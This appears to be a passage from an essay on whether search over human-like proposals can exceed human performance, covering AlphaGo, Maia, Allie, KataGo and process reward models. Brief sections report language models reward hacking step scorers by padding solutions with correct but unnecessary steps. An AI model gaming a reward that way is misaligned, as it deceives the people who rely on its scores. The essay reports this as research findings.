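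Suppose that at the junction A and B have equal priors, the turning has a prior of 0.1, the other ways down share the remaining 0.9, and c is 1. B scores 0.5 on its first visit, untried steps start at zero, and ties go to the likelier step. At first, every simulation that goes over the pass returns 0.3, so the search spends most of its time on A. The growing bonus occasionally sends it back to B, and after about 290 simulations it tries the turning. Every simulation from then on goes to B, but A already has about 260 visits, and B doesn't overtake it until about simulation 520. A program that stopped after 400 simulations would still choose the main road, even though it had found the better one.

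The wait depends heavily on the prior. If locals took the turning one time in a hundred, the search would first try it after about 430,000 simulations. In this set-up, it would never try a turning with a prior of zero. Programs that give untried steps a higher starting score try them sooner, but the prior still determines most of what a limited search looks at.

A prior from human games has an advantage here. AlphaGo played worse when Silver and colleagues took the prior from a stronger network, which had practised against itself. They attributed this to humans choosing "a diverse beam of promising moves", while the stronger network concentrated on the single best move. For a proposer inside a search, suggesting several plausible steps seems more useful than being right about the best one.

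### The penalty for leaving the prior

AlphaGo's designers built the PUCT formula by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. Let y(a) be the share of visits that goes to step a. As the search runs, these shares track the distribution that maximises

Σ q(a) × y(a) − λ × KL(prior, y), with λ = c × √N / (K + N),

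where q(a) is the search's current value for step a, N is the number of simulations and K is the number of available steps. The search is looking for high value, and it pays a penalty for moving away from the human-like proposer.

For a prior that gives every step nonzero probability, the solution is y(a) = λ × P(a) / (α − q(a)), where α is the number that makes the shares add up to one. For large N, λ is roughly c/√N, so quadrupling the number of simulations halves the penalty. A search with a human-like prior therefore starts close to human behaviour and moves away from it as computation grows.

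This penalty also restricts the search less than it seems to. The divergence puts the prior first and the search's distribution second, the reverse of the usual penalty for keeping an agent close to human behaviour. Suppose the search already has accurate values of 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B, and has run 100 simulations with c = 1, so λ is about 0.098. The table shows the share of visits B would get under each version of the penalty.

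| Prior on B | Penalty in tree search, KL(prior, y) | Usual penalty, KL(y, prior) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 68% | 18% |

Even when the proposer suggests B one time in a hundred, B gets about two thirds of the visits under the tree-search penalty once its value is known. The prior mainly affects how long the search takes to discover that value.

Visit counts lag behind this ideal solution, as the 520 simulations at the junction illustrate. Grill and colleagues replaced the counts with the exact solution in a program that learned the video game Ms. Pac-Man. With 5 simulations per step, the program did much better than it had with the counts, but with about 24 or more the difference was small.

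The constant c gives designers some control over how far a search departs from its prior. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used priors that imitate human chess and Go players. With a very large c, the search reproduces the imitation, and with a c close to zero, it picks the move with the highest Q. At moderate settings, it predicted human moves slightly better than imitation alone, so people seem to look ahead a little when they choose moves.

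### Why a lower temperature is not lookahead

Lowering a language model's *temperature* also concentrates its choices on good continuations, and takes less computation. At temperature τ, the system raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of one half, a choice between 80% and 20% becomes about 94% and 6%. This happens at every token, but each adjustment uses only the probabilities for the next token, so it does not look ahead to how likely the whole text will be.

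Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this a common misconception. They compare low temperature with the *power distribution*, which raises the probability of each *complete* text to a power α and then rescales. The table uses their two-token example with α = 2 and the numbers adjusted to add up to one.

| First token | Complete texts | Plain sampling | Temperature ½ | Power distribution |
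|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | one, with probability 0.45 | 45% | 40% | 57% |
| b | two, with probability 0.275 each | 55% | 60% | 43% |

The most likely complete text starts with a, but lowering the temperature makes a less common because b is the more likely first token. The power distribution takes the same low-temperature weights, 0.45² for a and 0.55² for b, and multiplies each by the sum of the squared probabilities of everything that could follow. That sum is 1 for a and ½ for b, which is enough to put a ahead. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes lowering the temperature as a local change at each token, and the power distribution as a reweighting of whole trajectories.

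Computing the factor exactly would require going through every possible continuation. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting a draft from a random point onwards, and keeping or rejecting the new version according to how probable each version is under the model. *Power-SMC* (2026) is closer to beam search. It extends several partial texts at low temperature, then reweights them and copies the better ones to correct for what low-temperature sampling leaves out.

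One of Karan and Du's models solved 49.6% of 500 competition mathematics problems with plain sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with their method, which generates about nine times as many tokens. So most of the gain came without lookahead, probably because low temperature removes careless slips. The rest may not carry over to harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the method with another small model on 90 problems from a more difficult competition. The model scored 10.0%, the same as with plain sampling and slightly below the 11.1% it got by always taking the most likely token.

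Even exact power sampling looks ahead for probable journeys, but the driver needs a good one. Suppose the local takes A and B equally often, so that he drives over the pass and down the unmarked turning on 5% of his journeys. With α = 4, the setting Karan and Du used, power sampling reduces that share to about 0.006%. Lowering the temperature to a quarter instead reduces it to about 0.008%.

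## Evidence from Go and chess programs with human-trained moves

Board games are a good place to test the argument because people have recorded millions of games for a model to imitate, the rules determine who won, and Elo ratings rate humans and programs on the same scale. Since 2016, several programs have taken their moves from a model of human play and used an evaluator to choose among them. Some of these evaluators had learned only from human games, and others were far stronger than any person.

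### AlphaGo, part by part

AlphaGo's proposer learned from 29.4 million positions in 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server. The players were mostly strong amateurs, ranked from 6 to 9 dan (9 is the server's top rank). On positions it had not seen, the proposer predicted the player's move about 55% of the time.

To find out what each part contributed, Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between versions of the program with some parts removed. Each version had about five seconds a move, and all but the last ran on a single machine.

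| What proposed the moves | What evaluated positions | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Human-trained network, no search | nothing | 1517 |
| Human-trained network | value network | 2177 |
| Human-trained network | rollouts | 2416 |
| Much simpler model of move patterns | value network and rollouts | 2077 |
| Human-trained network | value network and rollouts | 2890 |
| Human-trained network, many machines | value network and rollouts | 3140 |

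Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, had a rating of 2908 on this scale.

The version with rollouts alone bears most directly on the ceiling claim, because it used nothing from self-play. Both its proposer and the fast policy that played the rollouts to the end were trained to imitate human moves. The fast policy picked the human's move only 24% of the time, but it needed two microseconds per move, compared with about three milliseconds for the main network. The search chose moves using only these rollouts, whose winners were determined by the rules of Go. It was rated 899 points above the proposer alone and won about 96% of the games between them.

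Silver and colleagues estimate that 230 points correspond to about one amateur rank, and the commercial program Crazy Stone, which held 6 dan on KGS, was rated 1929. On that basis, the proposer alone was roughly 4 dan, weaker than the players it had learned from. *KataGo v1.15.x*, an announcement on a Go forum, gives a similar figure for other networks that imitate people: 4 or 5 dan on KGS without search. With rollouts, AlphaGo was roughly 8 dan. So choosing at every move, with an evaluator built from human games and the rules, brought the imitator back up to the level of the people it imitated, though it was still almost 500 points below Fan Hui.

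The value network added another 474 Elo points, which brought the single-machine version level with Fan Hui. It learned from 30 million positions, each from a different game that the stronger, self-taught policy played against itself. AlphaGo at full strength therefore shows what human-like proposals can achieve when the evaluator has learned from better play than the proposer's.

Silver and colleagues tried training a value network on the human games, but it memorised them. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it was trained on and 0.37 on new ones, compared with 0.226 and 0.234 for the network trained on self-play. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so 160,000 games provide only 160,000 results to learn from, however many positions they contain. The failure seems to come from a shortage of games, and it doesn't show that the results of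 human games are unsuitable for teaching a program to evaluate positions.

(Only ten games connect the programs directly to Fan Hui. The version on many machines won all five formal games and three of the five informal ones, which were faster. The gap between 3140 and 2908 is therefore quite uncertain, and professional ranks go up to 9 dan, so beating Fan Hui was not yet superhuman play.)

The tournament also shows that a proposer's own strength is a poor guide to its usefulness in search. The self-taught policy beat the human-trained one in more than 80% of their games without search, but made AlphaGo weaker when it supplied the proposals. Speed also matters. A larger human-trained network, which averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, won 69% of its games against the standard network when neither searched. When used in the search, it won 5%, because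 each prediction took more than eleven times as long and the program could examine far fewer positions.

### Evaluators that learned from people

Jacob and colleagues used proposers and evaluators trained on human games. For chess they used Maia, a family of networks that imitate players of a given rating on the website Lichess, each trained on about 10 million games. For Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. Each network predicts both the next move and the result of the game, so it can serve as both proposer and evaluator in a tree search. The searches used only 50 playouts (simulations) per move.

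They measured how often the search chose the move a person had played. They also ran 1,000 games between the search and the same network without search, and measured how often the search won, counting draws as half a win. The table shows the results for the Maia network that imitates players rated 1900 to 1999, and for the Go network. A smaller c lets the search depart further from the human prior.

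| Setting | Chess: human moves matched | Chess: score against bare network | Go: human moves matched | Go: score against bare network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| c = 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| c = 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| c = 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

At c = 2, the search matched human moves best and was about 350 Elo points stronger than the bare network in chess. Lowering c to 0.5 raised the advantage to about 490 points in chess and 570 in Go, but the search then matched human moves less often than the bare network did.

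Jacob and colleagues repeated the games at a temperature of 0.3, where both sides rarely play an unlikely move, and the scores hardly changed (86% in chess and 85% in Go at c = 2). This suggests that search was doing more than removing the slips that come from sampling moves at random.

Jacob and colleagues note that the bare Maia network plays hundreds of rating points below the people it imitates, except in very fast games. An advantage of 350 points over that network may therefore only close the gap, though they did not test this against humans. The improvement in matching human moves also suggests this, since it was 0.8 percentage points for three-minute games and 2.2 for the longest games they tested. People with more time presumably look further ahead, and a little search imitates that part of their play, which the bare network misses.

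*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) tested a program called Allie against human players. Allie is a language model retrained on 91 million blitz games from Lichess, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. It uses the two players' ratings and the moves so far to predict the next move, how long a person would think about it, and the result of the game. Its training used no chess engine or self-play.

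Over several weeks, Allie and Maia played 7,483 games against 2,412 Lichess players. Of Allie's four versions, one sampled moves from the human distribution, one always played the most likely move for a player rated 2500, and two used tree search. The fixed search ran 50 simulations for every move. The adaptive search averaged 50 but ran more when the model predicted that a person would think longer. The table gives each version's performance rating, which is the rating implied by its results against those opponents.

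| Version of Allie | Against players rated about 1100 | Against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled moves, no search | 1134 | 2136 |
| Likeliest move, no search | 1799 | 2260 |
| Fixed search | 1180 | 2318 |
| Adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 |

If the games were spread evenly, each of these figures comes from fewer than 200 games, so they could easily be off by a few tens of points. Most of the differences in the right-hand column are larger than that. Adaptive search gained 392 points against the strongest group. Playing the most likely move gained 124 points without an evaluator, so part of the 392 may come from avoiding careless moves. Adaptive search gained 210 points more than fixed search, although both used the same computation on average. Where the program searches evidently matters a lot, as it did in the 60-step task when only one step was decisive.

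A rating of 2528 against players rated 2500 is strong but not superhuman. On Lichess, 2500 puts a player in the top 0.4%, while Zhang and colleagues place the best professionals at around 3000. Their aim was an even game at every level rather than the strongest possible play, so the sampling version and both searching versions adjusted to the opponent's rating. This probably explains why search added only 62 points against beginners. Against them, Allie proposed beginners' moves, and its evaluator predicted how a game between beginners would end. Losing a piece affects that prediction less when either side may soon lose another.

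The searching versions matched human moves 55.9% of the time on recorded games, compared with 55.7% without search. Search may have changed more than one move in 500, because matches gained in some positions can offset matches lost in others. The match rate averaged over all moves barely reflects a gain of almost 400 rating points.

### How much a few moves are worth

*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) makes that less surprising. It studies chess players who cheat by consulting an engine only once or twice a game, to avoid detection. Keren simulated this with two copies of the engine Stockfish, both set to a rating of 1500. A third copy at full strength, about 3190, could play a limited number of White's moves. Each figure in the table is an average over a million games, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

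| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| One move at a random point | 0.512 |
| Five moves at random points | 0.585 |
| One well-timed move | 0.71 |
| Two well-timed moves | 0.82 |

To decide when to play a strong move, Keren's program estimated how much the move would improve the final result if both sides then went back to playing weakly. It played the move only if this gain was larger than what it could expect from waiting. One strong move per game timed this way adds about 140 Elo points, and two add about 255. With a simpler rule based on fixed thresholds, up to four strong moves per game raised the score to 0.907, a gain of nearly 400 Elo points.

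One strong move at a random point did almost nothing, so nearly all of the benefit came from knowing when to step in. The superhuman evaluator supplied both that knowledge and the moves, which could be ones that no 1500-rated person would consider. The result therefore shows how much a single good choice can help, but provides little evidence about what human-like proposals can do.

The players were engines, and people are worse at holding on to an advantage. From positions at move 30 with an expected score of 0.75, the weak engine averaged 0.81, while Lichess players rated 1500 to 1520 averaged 0.64. Keren subtracts 0.08 to account for this, which gives a rough estimate of 0.63 for human players with one well-timed move.

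### Human style with a superhuman evaluator

KataGo is an open-source Go program developed by David Wu, who also worked on the experiments by Jacob and colleagues. Its main network learned from self-play and is usually superhuman when combined with search. In July 2024 KataGo gained a second network, trained on many human games to predict the moves of players of different ranks and periods. *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, the release notes for that version, compares the second network's raw predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading".

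KataGo's *Analysis Engine*, part of its documentation, explains how to combine the two networks. To get a human style at a higher level of play, it suggests searching all the moves that people are likely to make, then picking one at random with probability proportional to

(human probability of the move) × exp(utility / 0.5).

The utility comes from the main network, and a difference of 0.5 corresponds to about 25 percentage points of winning chance. Suppose strong players choose move X 60% of the time and move Y 5% of the time. If X's utility is 0.5 lower than Y's, X's weight is 0.6 × e^(−1) ≈ 0.22 against 0.05 for Y, so X is still more than four times as likely to be chosen. If X's utility is 1.5 lower, its weight drops to 0.03 and Y becomes more likely. The rule therefore removes serious blunders but leaves many smaller mistakes.

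This is also the exact solution to a problem from the discussion of tree search, which is to maximise expected utility minus λ × KL(y, prior), with λ = 0.5. The KL term is the usual penalty for keeping an agent close to human behaviour. A designer can lower λ to get stronger play, but the program will then play less like a human.

A later release added a ready-made configuration that combines a 9-dan human model with search. KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis + more bugfixes* describes the configuration's play as very strong, "possibly mildly-superhuman", with a noticeable human bias in style. This is a developer's impression, and the release notes include no games to support it. It is plausible because the evaluator was already superhuman, and the program only has to avoid losing too much of that strength. For the same reason, it is weak evidence for the more interesting version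 of the reply, in which the evaluator judges no better than a person.

The documentation also covers using the human-trained network both to propose moves and to evaluate positions. Even a few simulations per move then typically make the program stronger than the rank it imitates, because search solves tactical problems that players of that rank would get wrong. At high dan levels, the network may need some search to match the strength of the players it imitates. Both observations fit the results from AlphaGo, Maia and Allie.

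### How strictly human the candidates were

None of these chess and Go programs has a rule against moves that people would not play. A tree search with a human prior will eventually explore such moves if it runs enough simulations.

This hardly matters in the smallest searches, which in practice chose among moves that people do play. Jacob and colleagues matched human moves best with c = 2 and 49 simulations below the starting position. In that setting, a move with a human probability of one in a thousand gets a bonus of at most 2 × 0.001 × √49 = 0.014. A favourite with a probability of one half gets 2 × 0.5 × √49 / 41 ≈ 0.17 even after 40 visits. Since an untried move starts with the average value of those already tried, the search will almost never try the rare one. The same reasoning doesn't apply to AlphaGo, which could run about 1,000 rollouts a second on each processor thread.

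Jacob and colleagues did impose a strict limit in another game, Diplomacy. Seven players each command several armies and fleets, and all give their orders at the same time. In the version they used, players cannot talk to each other. For each player, the program considered at most 30 sets of orders, those that a network trained to imitate people rated most likely. It looked one turn ahead, scored the outcomes with a value network also trained on human games, and computed a strategy that did well against the other players' likely choices.

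They tested this against a mixed pool of eight programs, in which equally good players would average 14.3%. The imitation network alone scored 7.9%. Choosing among its 30 likeliest suggestions raised this to 31.3%, and adding a light penalty for moving away from the human distribution raised it to 32.9%. So even with every candidate drawn from the human model, an evaluator based only on human games roughly quadrupled the score. All the opponents were programs, so the test didn't measure strength against people, though Jacob and colleagues report that a similar earlier program had reached human level.

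Hsueh and Ikeda, in *Improvement of Move Naturalness for Playing Good-Quality Games with Middle-Level Players*, take the opposite approach and have a superhuman program propose the moves, so that people get a good game with natural-looking moves. This limits how bad a move can be but sets no human limit on how good it can be, so it doesn't test how strong play can get when the proposed moves are human-like.

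A direct test in chess would take few resources. Stockfish at full strength could choose only among the k moves to which Maia assigns the highest probability, and play rated games at each value of k from 2 to 20. This would show how much limiting the candidates to human-like moves reduces playing strength when the evaluator is very strong.

### What separates expert from superhuman play

The network that proposes moves explains little of the difference in strength between versions of AlphaGo, because the version rated 1517 and the one rated 3140 used the same human-trained network. Its quality did matter, since replacing it with simple move patterns lowered the program's rating by 813 points. But replacing it with the self-taught network also made the program worse, even though that network was the stronger player on its own.

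More search made AlphaGo much stronger, but the gains diminished. In a separate test with two seconds a move, its Elo rating rose from 2203 with one search thread to 2890 with 40, on the same machine and with the same networks. Running on many machines, with 40 threads and 176 graphics processors, raised it to 3140, but increasing that to 64 threads and 280 processors added only 28 points. Making up for a worse evaluator with search alone would therefore have taken a lot of computing power.

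The most obvious difference between the stronger and weaker programs is the evaluator. Programs whose evaluators came from human games reached the level of strong human players, or roughly recovered the playing strength that imitation had lost. In Go, every version that reached professional level had an evaluator that learned from self-play.

None of these experiments combined a good human-trained evaluator with a large search, so they don't show whether such an evaluator can take a program past human level. Maia and Allie searched about 50 positions per move. AlphaGo with rollouts alone searched far more, but it evaluated positions with a policy that correctly predicted the human move one time in four.

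In principle, such a program should approach perfect play with enough search, because the choices of a Monte Carlo tree search converge on perfect play as the number of simulations grows, as Silver and colleagues point out. The search eventually reaches finished games, which are scored by the rules instead of the evaluator. A better evaluator mainly reduces how much search is needed. The convergence depends on the game having an end that the search can reach and rules that determine who won. A driver choosing roads may have the equivalent of these, but someone writing a policy paper does not.

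It is hard to guess how much search a human-trained evaluator would need. According to KataGo's documentation, its human-trained network can misjudge who is winning. In recorded handicap games, for example, White is usually the stronger player, and after a big swing people resign or lose their composure. The network's judgements may accurately predict what people would do next, but they are poor guides for a program that will play differently from that point. A larger search also finds more positions that the evaluator overrates.

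Testing Allie with its ratings fixed at the top of the human range, while increasing the search from 50 simulations to 500, 5,000 and 50,000, could settle part of this. If its results against the best human players kept improving past an even score, then human proposals and human judgement would be enough for superhuman chess. If they levelled off near a rating of 3000, superhuman play would probably also require an evaluator that has learned from something better than human games.

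## Can an evaluator judge unfinished work?

An evaluator for chess or Go can learn from finished games what a winning position looks like at move 40. Nobody has a comparable record for half an essay or the first third of a research project. Step-level selection still requires the evaluator to judge such unfinished work, and the argument's second premise is that it can.

"Judging a step" can mean three things. A step is *valid* if it breaks no rules, and *promising* if a good result is likely to follow from it. *Final quality* is how good the finished work is. For the driver, a turning is valid if the road is open to cars, and promising if a good journey is still possible along it. She learns the quality of the journey only when she arrives.

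Few evaluators are good at all three. A proof checker, which tests each line of a formal proof against the rules of logic, settles validity but provides no information about promise. It will accept a proof that establishes 2 + 2 = 4, then 3 + 3 = 6, and carries on like this forever. A chess engine is very good at judging promise. A human overseer is often best at final quality. Someone who couldn't design a kitchen can tell after a week of cooking in it whether the design works. (This is less true of results that take decades to appear, or of flaws that only an expert would notice.)

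In *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026) built planning tasks that separate these judgements. One program checks whether a plan is feasible and another scores it. For some training runs, a solver also supplies the value of each partial plan. Real tasks often come with some version of the feasibility check and the score, but seldom with values for partial plans.

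Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, show how validity and promise should combine. If the aim is to sample solutions in proportion to how likely they are to be correct, the weight of each possible next step is

P × V × Q,

where P is the proposer's probability for the step, V is the probability that the step is correct, and Q is the expected success of the proposer's continuations from there. Suppose a model might restate the problem (P = 0.6, V = 0.99, Q = 0.2) or try a substitution (P = 0.2, V = 0.9, Q = 0.7). Using only P and V, the model restates the problem 77% of the time. With Q included, the two options are about equally likely. Fadeeva and colleagues describe this failure in real models, which can restate a problem or list its constraints, and get high marks for correctness, without getting any closer to a solution.

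Models can also learn to exploit an evaluator that only checks validity. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), several studies found that models trained on mathematics with rewards from such evaluators often added many correct but unnecessary steps without improving their answers.

### How accurate the evaluator has to be

The 60-step task gives a rough idea of the accuracy required. Suppose that at each step the evaluator chooses between a good option and a bad one, and picks the good one with probability q. The expected number of good steps is 60q, and the chance that all 60 are good is q^60.

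| q | Expected good steps | Chance that all 60 are good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | about 10^−18 |
| 0.6 | 36 | about 5 × 10^−14 |
| 0.9 | 54 | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 57 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 59.4 | 55% |
| 0.999 | 59.9 | 94% |

A perfect evaluator choosing among ten whole solutions gets one with about 36 good steps. A step-level evaluator does better if it chooses correctly more than 60% of the time (q > 0.6), even though it uses only 120 step samples instead of 600. But if a single bad step spoils the result, q has to be about 0.989 for a 50% chance of success.

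Having the evaluator judge each step several times can help. If q is 0.9 and the evaluator's errors are independent, the majority of five judgements is right 99.1% of the time, and the chance of 60 good steps rises from 0.2% to about 60%. But if the evaluator has learned to rate a certain kind of bad step highly, all five judgements of such a step will repeat that error.

### Step scorers for language models

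A *process reward model* is a learned evaluator that scores the steps of a language model's reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained one on people's judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions, and made the idea well known. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) then argued that using more computation to answer a question can be more effective than using a larger model. Process reward models seemed a natural way to direct that computation.

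Evaluators of unfinished work measure different things. In the human-labelled data, a solution stops at its first mistake, so a scorer trained on it mostly learns to judge whether the steps so far are valid. Other scorers learn to judge how likely a partial solution is to lead to the right answer. To train theirs, Fadeeva and colleagues had a model continue each partial solution ten times and recorded how many continuations reached the right answer.

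DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried step scorers and tree search early in developing its reasoning model R1, but abandoned both. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises its reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned step scorer also leads to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing what the scores are supposed to measure, and retraining the scorer adds work. Tree search failed partly because the value model that guided it was hard to train.

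DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a further reason why promise is hard to judge in long chains of thought. Models that reason this way often reflect on what they have written and revise it. A partial response reveals little about the final answer because it may contain a mistake that the model is about to correct.

A small experiment in the report also supports this. PPO, a standard training method, uses a value model to predict the final reward from a partial response, and a setting called λ controls how much training relies on those predictions. With λ at its usual value of 0.95, PPO did considerably worse on a mathematics task than DeepSeek's own method, which has no value model. PPO nearly matched that method when λ was 1.0, which credits each token with the actual final reward instead of a prediction made partway.

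These results don't rule out step-level selection. DeepSeek was training a model, which gradually changes the proposer to suit the evaluator. Selection alone doesn't change the proposer. Researchers have also continued to work on search. *DeepSearch* (2025), for example, uses Monte Carlo tree search during training, on problems whose answers a program can check.

The most direct test of the premise is to use the same scorer to choose among whole solutions and, separately, among candidates at every step. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports both results for several scorers on six sets of mathematics problems. The same 7-billion-parameter model proposed the options throughout, and the scorer chose from eight each time. The table shows average accuracy.

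| Scorer | Best of 8 whole solutions | Best of 8 at each step |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 44.3% | 43.0% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 47.0% | 44.9% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 43.1% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 47.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| R-PRM-7B-DPO | 49.6% | 49.4% |
| GPRM-4B | 50.1% | 55.0% |
| GPRM-14B | 51.0% | 55.0% |

A single attempt was right 41.0% of the time, and taking the most common of eight answers raised this to 48.0%. All six ordinary scorers did worse when they chose steps, and only one then exceeded 48.0%.

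GPRM, the scorer the paper introduces, did better because it judges steps as part of complete solutions rather than unfinished work. In step-level selection, the proposer first completes each of the eight candidates into a full solution, and GPRM judges the step in light of what came next. This is close to the rollouts that Tesauro and Galperin used in backgammon. It also deals with the problem of later revisions, because a step that looks like a mistake may turn out to be a detour that the rest of the solution uses. In one analysis, showing the scorer the later steps cut the share of cases in which it misplaced the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%.

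GPRM's gain takes a lot of computation because it requires completing every candidate. In a comparison of token use with an earlier training stage of the 4-billion-parameter scorer, step-level selection needed about 61% more tokens than whole-solution selection. When the scorer was not given the continuations, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens, and step-level selection was only slightly ahead, at 48.6% to 47.8%. Most of the gain in the table also comes from a single competition, AMC23. Without it, the advantage of step-level selection falls from 4.9 points to 1.7 for the smaller GPRM, and from 4.0 points to 0.2 for the larger one.

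*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) compared choosing among whole solutions with a beam search that kept the best quarter of the candidates at each step. Both methods had the same number of solutions in progress at once, either 16 or 64. They were compared on four sets of problems, with two proposers and both numbers of solutions. Choosing among whole solutions did better in nine comparisons, beam search did better in five, and two were ties. Four of the five comparisons that favored beam search used 64 solutions and the proposer that was weaker on the harder problems. Some of the differences are tiny, and two of the problem sets have only 30 problems each, so the overall result is close to a draw.

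Cinquin and colleagues, who also found no gain from choosing steps, measured how well a step's score predicts whether the final answer is correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps from the end. The scores were also less reliable on types of problem that the scorer had not seen in training. Among the tree searches they tested, the best by average rank was a Monte Carlo tree search that used only the scores of finished solutions.

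Selection with current step scorers usually beats a single attempt, so the scores contain useful information. But they don't seem accurate enough to produce the large advantage calculated for the 60-step task. All of these tests used small models, mostly with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and a stronger evaluator might do much better.

### How search finds steps that only look good

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate also selects for evaluator errors that inflate the score. Suppose ten candidates all have a true value of 0.5, and the evaluator's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The top score will average about 0.65. The choice itself does no harm here, since the candidates are equally good, but the system's estimate of its position is now much too high.

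Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, use this effect to estimate how many candidates are worth considering. They assume that one of n candidates is correct, that its true quality is higher than the others' by Δ, and that random errors in the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best score among the wrong candidates then exceeds their true quality by roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). This cancels the correct candidate's advantage when

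n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

If the quality gap equals σ, the limit is between two and three candidates. At 2σ it is about 8, and at 3σ about 91. Small improvements in an evaluator can therefore allow a much wider search.

The paper's assumptions don't support its claim that search is expected to do harm beyond this limit. With a gap of 2.33σ, the limit is 16 candidates, and the correct one still gets the top score about 70% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. As long as the errors follow the same bell curve for good and bad candidates, a higher score is always some evidence of higher quality. Such errors alone can make search less useful, but they can't make choosing the top score worse on average than choosing at random.

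Experiments by Dalal and colleagues fit this reading. They ran beam searches with three models on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. With a process reward model as the evaluator, widening the beam from one to four improved accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. When they instead used perplexity, which measures how predictable a model finds its own text, accuracy did not change for one model and fell by 5.4 and 3.9 points for the other two. The larger fall is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it may be partly due to chance. If it is real, a likely explanation is that predictable steps are often empty, which would make the evaluator's error systematic.

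Search makes an evaluator's systematic errors more harmful because more candidates mean more chances to hit one. Suppose that one human-like step in 1,000 is a trap that gets the evaluator's top score but ruins the solution. A proposer working alone falls into a trap in 5.8% of its 60-step solutions. A system that picks the best of ten candidates at each step considers 600 steps and falls into a trap 45% of the time. With 100 candidates per step, it almost always does. Choosing among ten whole solutions also involves 600 steps, but the evaluator scores each solution after it is finished, so it may detect that one has failed.

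A sensible step can also be a trap. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) analyses problems with a common, easy line of reasoning and a rare, hard one, where only the hard one leads to the answer. If the step scorer rates the easy line higher where the two diverge, greedy selection takes it whenever it appears among the candidates. Drawing more candidates makes the easy line more likely to appear, and so makes failure more likely. Whole-solution selection can fail in the same way, but only after far more draws.

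Joo and Klabjan emphasise that these failures accumulate. In a greedy search, one fatal mistake at any step loses every route to the answer. A beam search gives some protection, because the last good candidate drops out only when bad ones fill the whole beam. That protection is weaker if the bad candidates resemble each other and the evaluator overrates them all for the same reason.

### Going back, and not always taking the top score

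An evaluator that notices mistakes late is still useful if the system can undo them. Suppose each choice in the 60-step task is right 90% of the time, a mistake always becomes obvious one step later, and a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. A system that goes back whenever it notices a mistake makes about 73 choices on average, compared with 60 for one that never goes back. Going back raises the chance of getting every step right from 0.2% to nearly 100%, provided something also checks the last step.

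Rohatgi and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm that tolerates errors in the evaluator. They first show how even small errors can accumulate. In their example, texts are made of the letters a, b and c, and any text without a c is acceptable. Acceptable texts should contain a and b equally often, but the evaluator overrates any partial text ending in a by a small factor, say 10%. A system that chooses letters in proportion to the scores will then pick a about 52.4% of the time. This would be hard to notice over 60 letters, but over 10,000 letters the system produces about 5,238 a's instead of 5,000. That is almost five standard deviations too many, which makes its texts quite different from the ones it should produce.

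The VGB algorithm can delete the latest step as well as add a new one, and it chooses between these moves at random, in proportion to their weights. The weight of adding a step is the proposer's probability for that step multiplied by the evaluator's score for the resulting partial solution. The weight of going back is the evaluator's score for the current partial solution. Suppose that score is 0.6, but the possible next steps score only 0.2 on average, weighted by the proposer's probabilities. The algorithm then goes back with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. When the evaluator has overrated a step, the steps after it usually score lower, so the algorithm tends to undo it.

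Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the scores of partial solutions are always within a constant factor of their true values, and the scores of finished solutions are exact, VGB produces finished solutions with the correct probabilities. Errors in the partial scores slow it down but don't distort the result. VGB is slow, though. Even with a perfect evaluator, it would step back about half the time, because the true value of a partial solution is the average value of its continuations. The number of moves grows at least as fast as the square of the solution's length.

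In experiments with small models, VGB balanced accuracy and variety better than block-by-block selection when completing strings of brackets. It also wrote more coherent 32-token sentences without the letter e than the usual method, which only blocks forbidden tokens as they come up. These tests mostly measured whether the outputs had the right variety. They show that backtracking can correct for a flawed evaluator, but not that it leads to much better reasoning.

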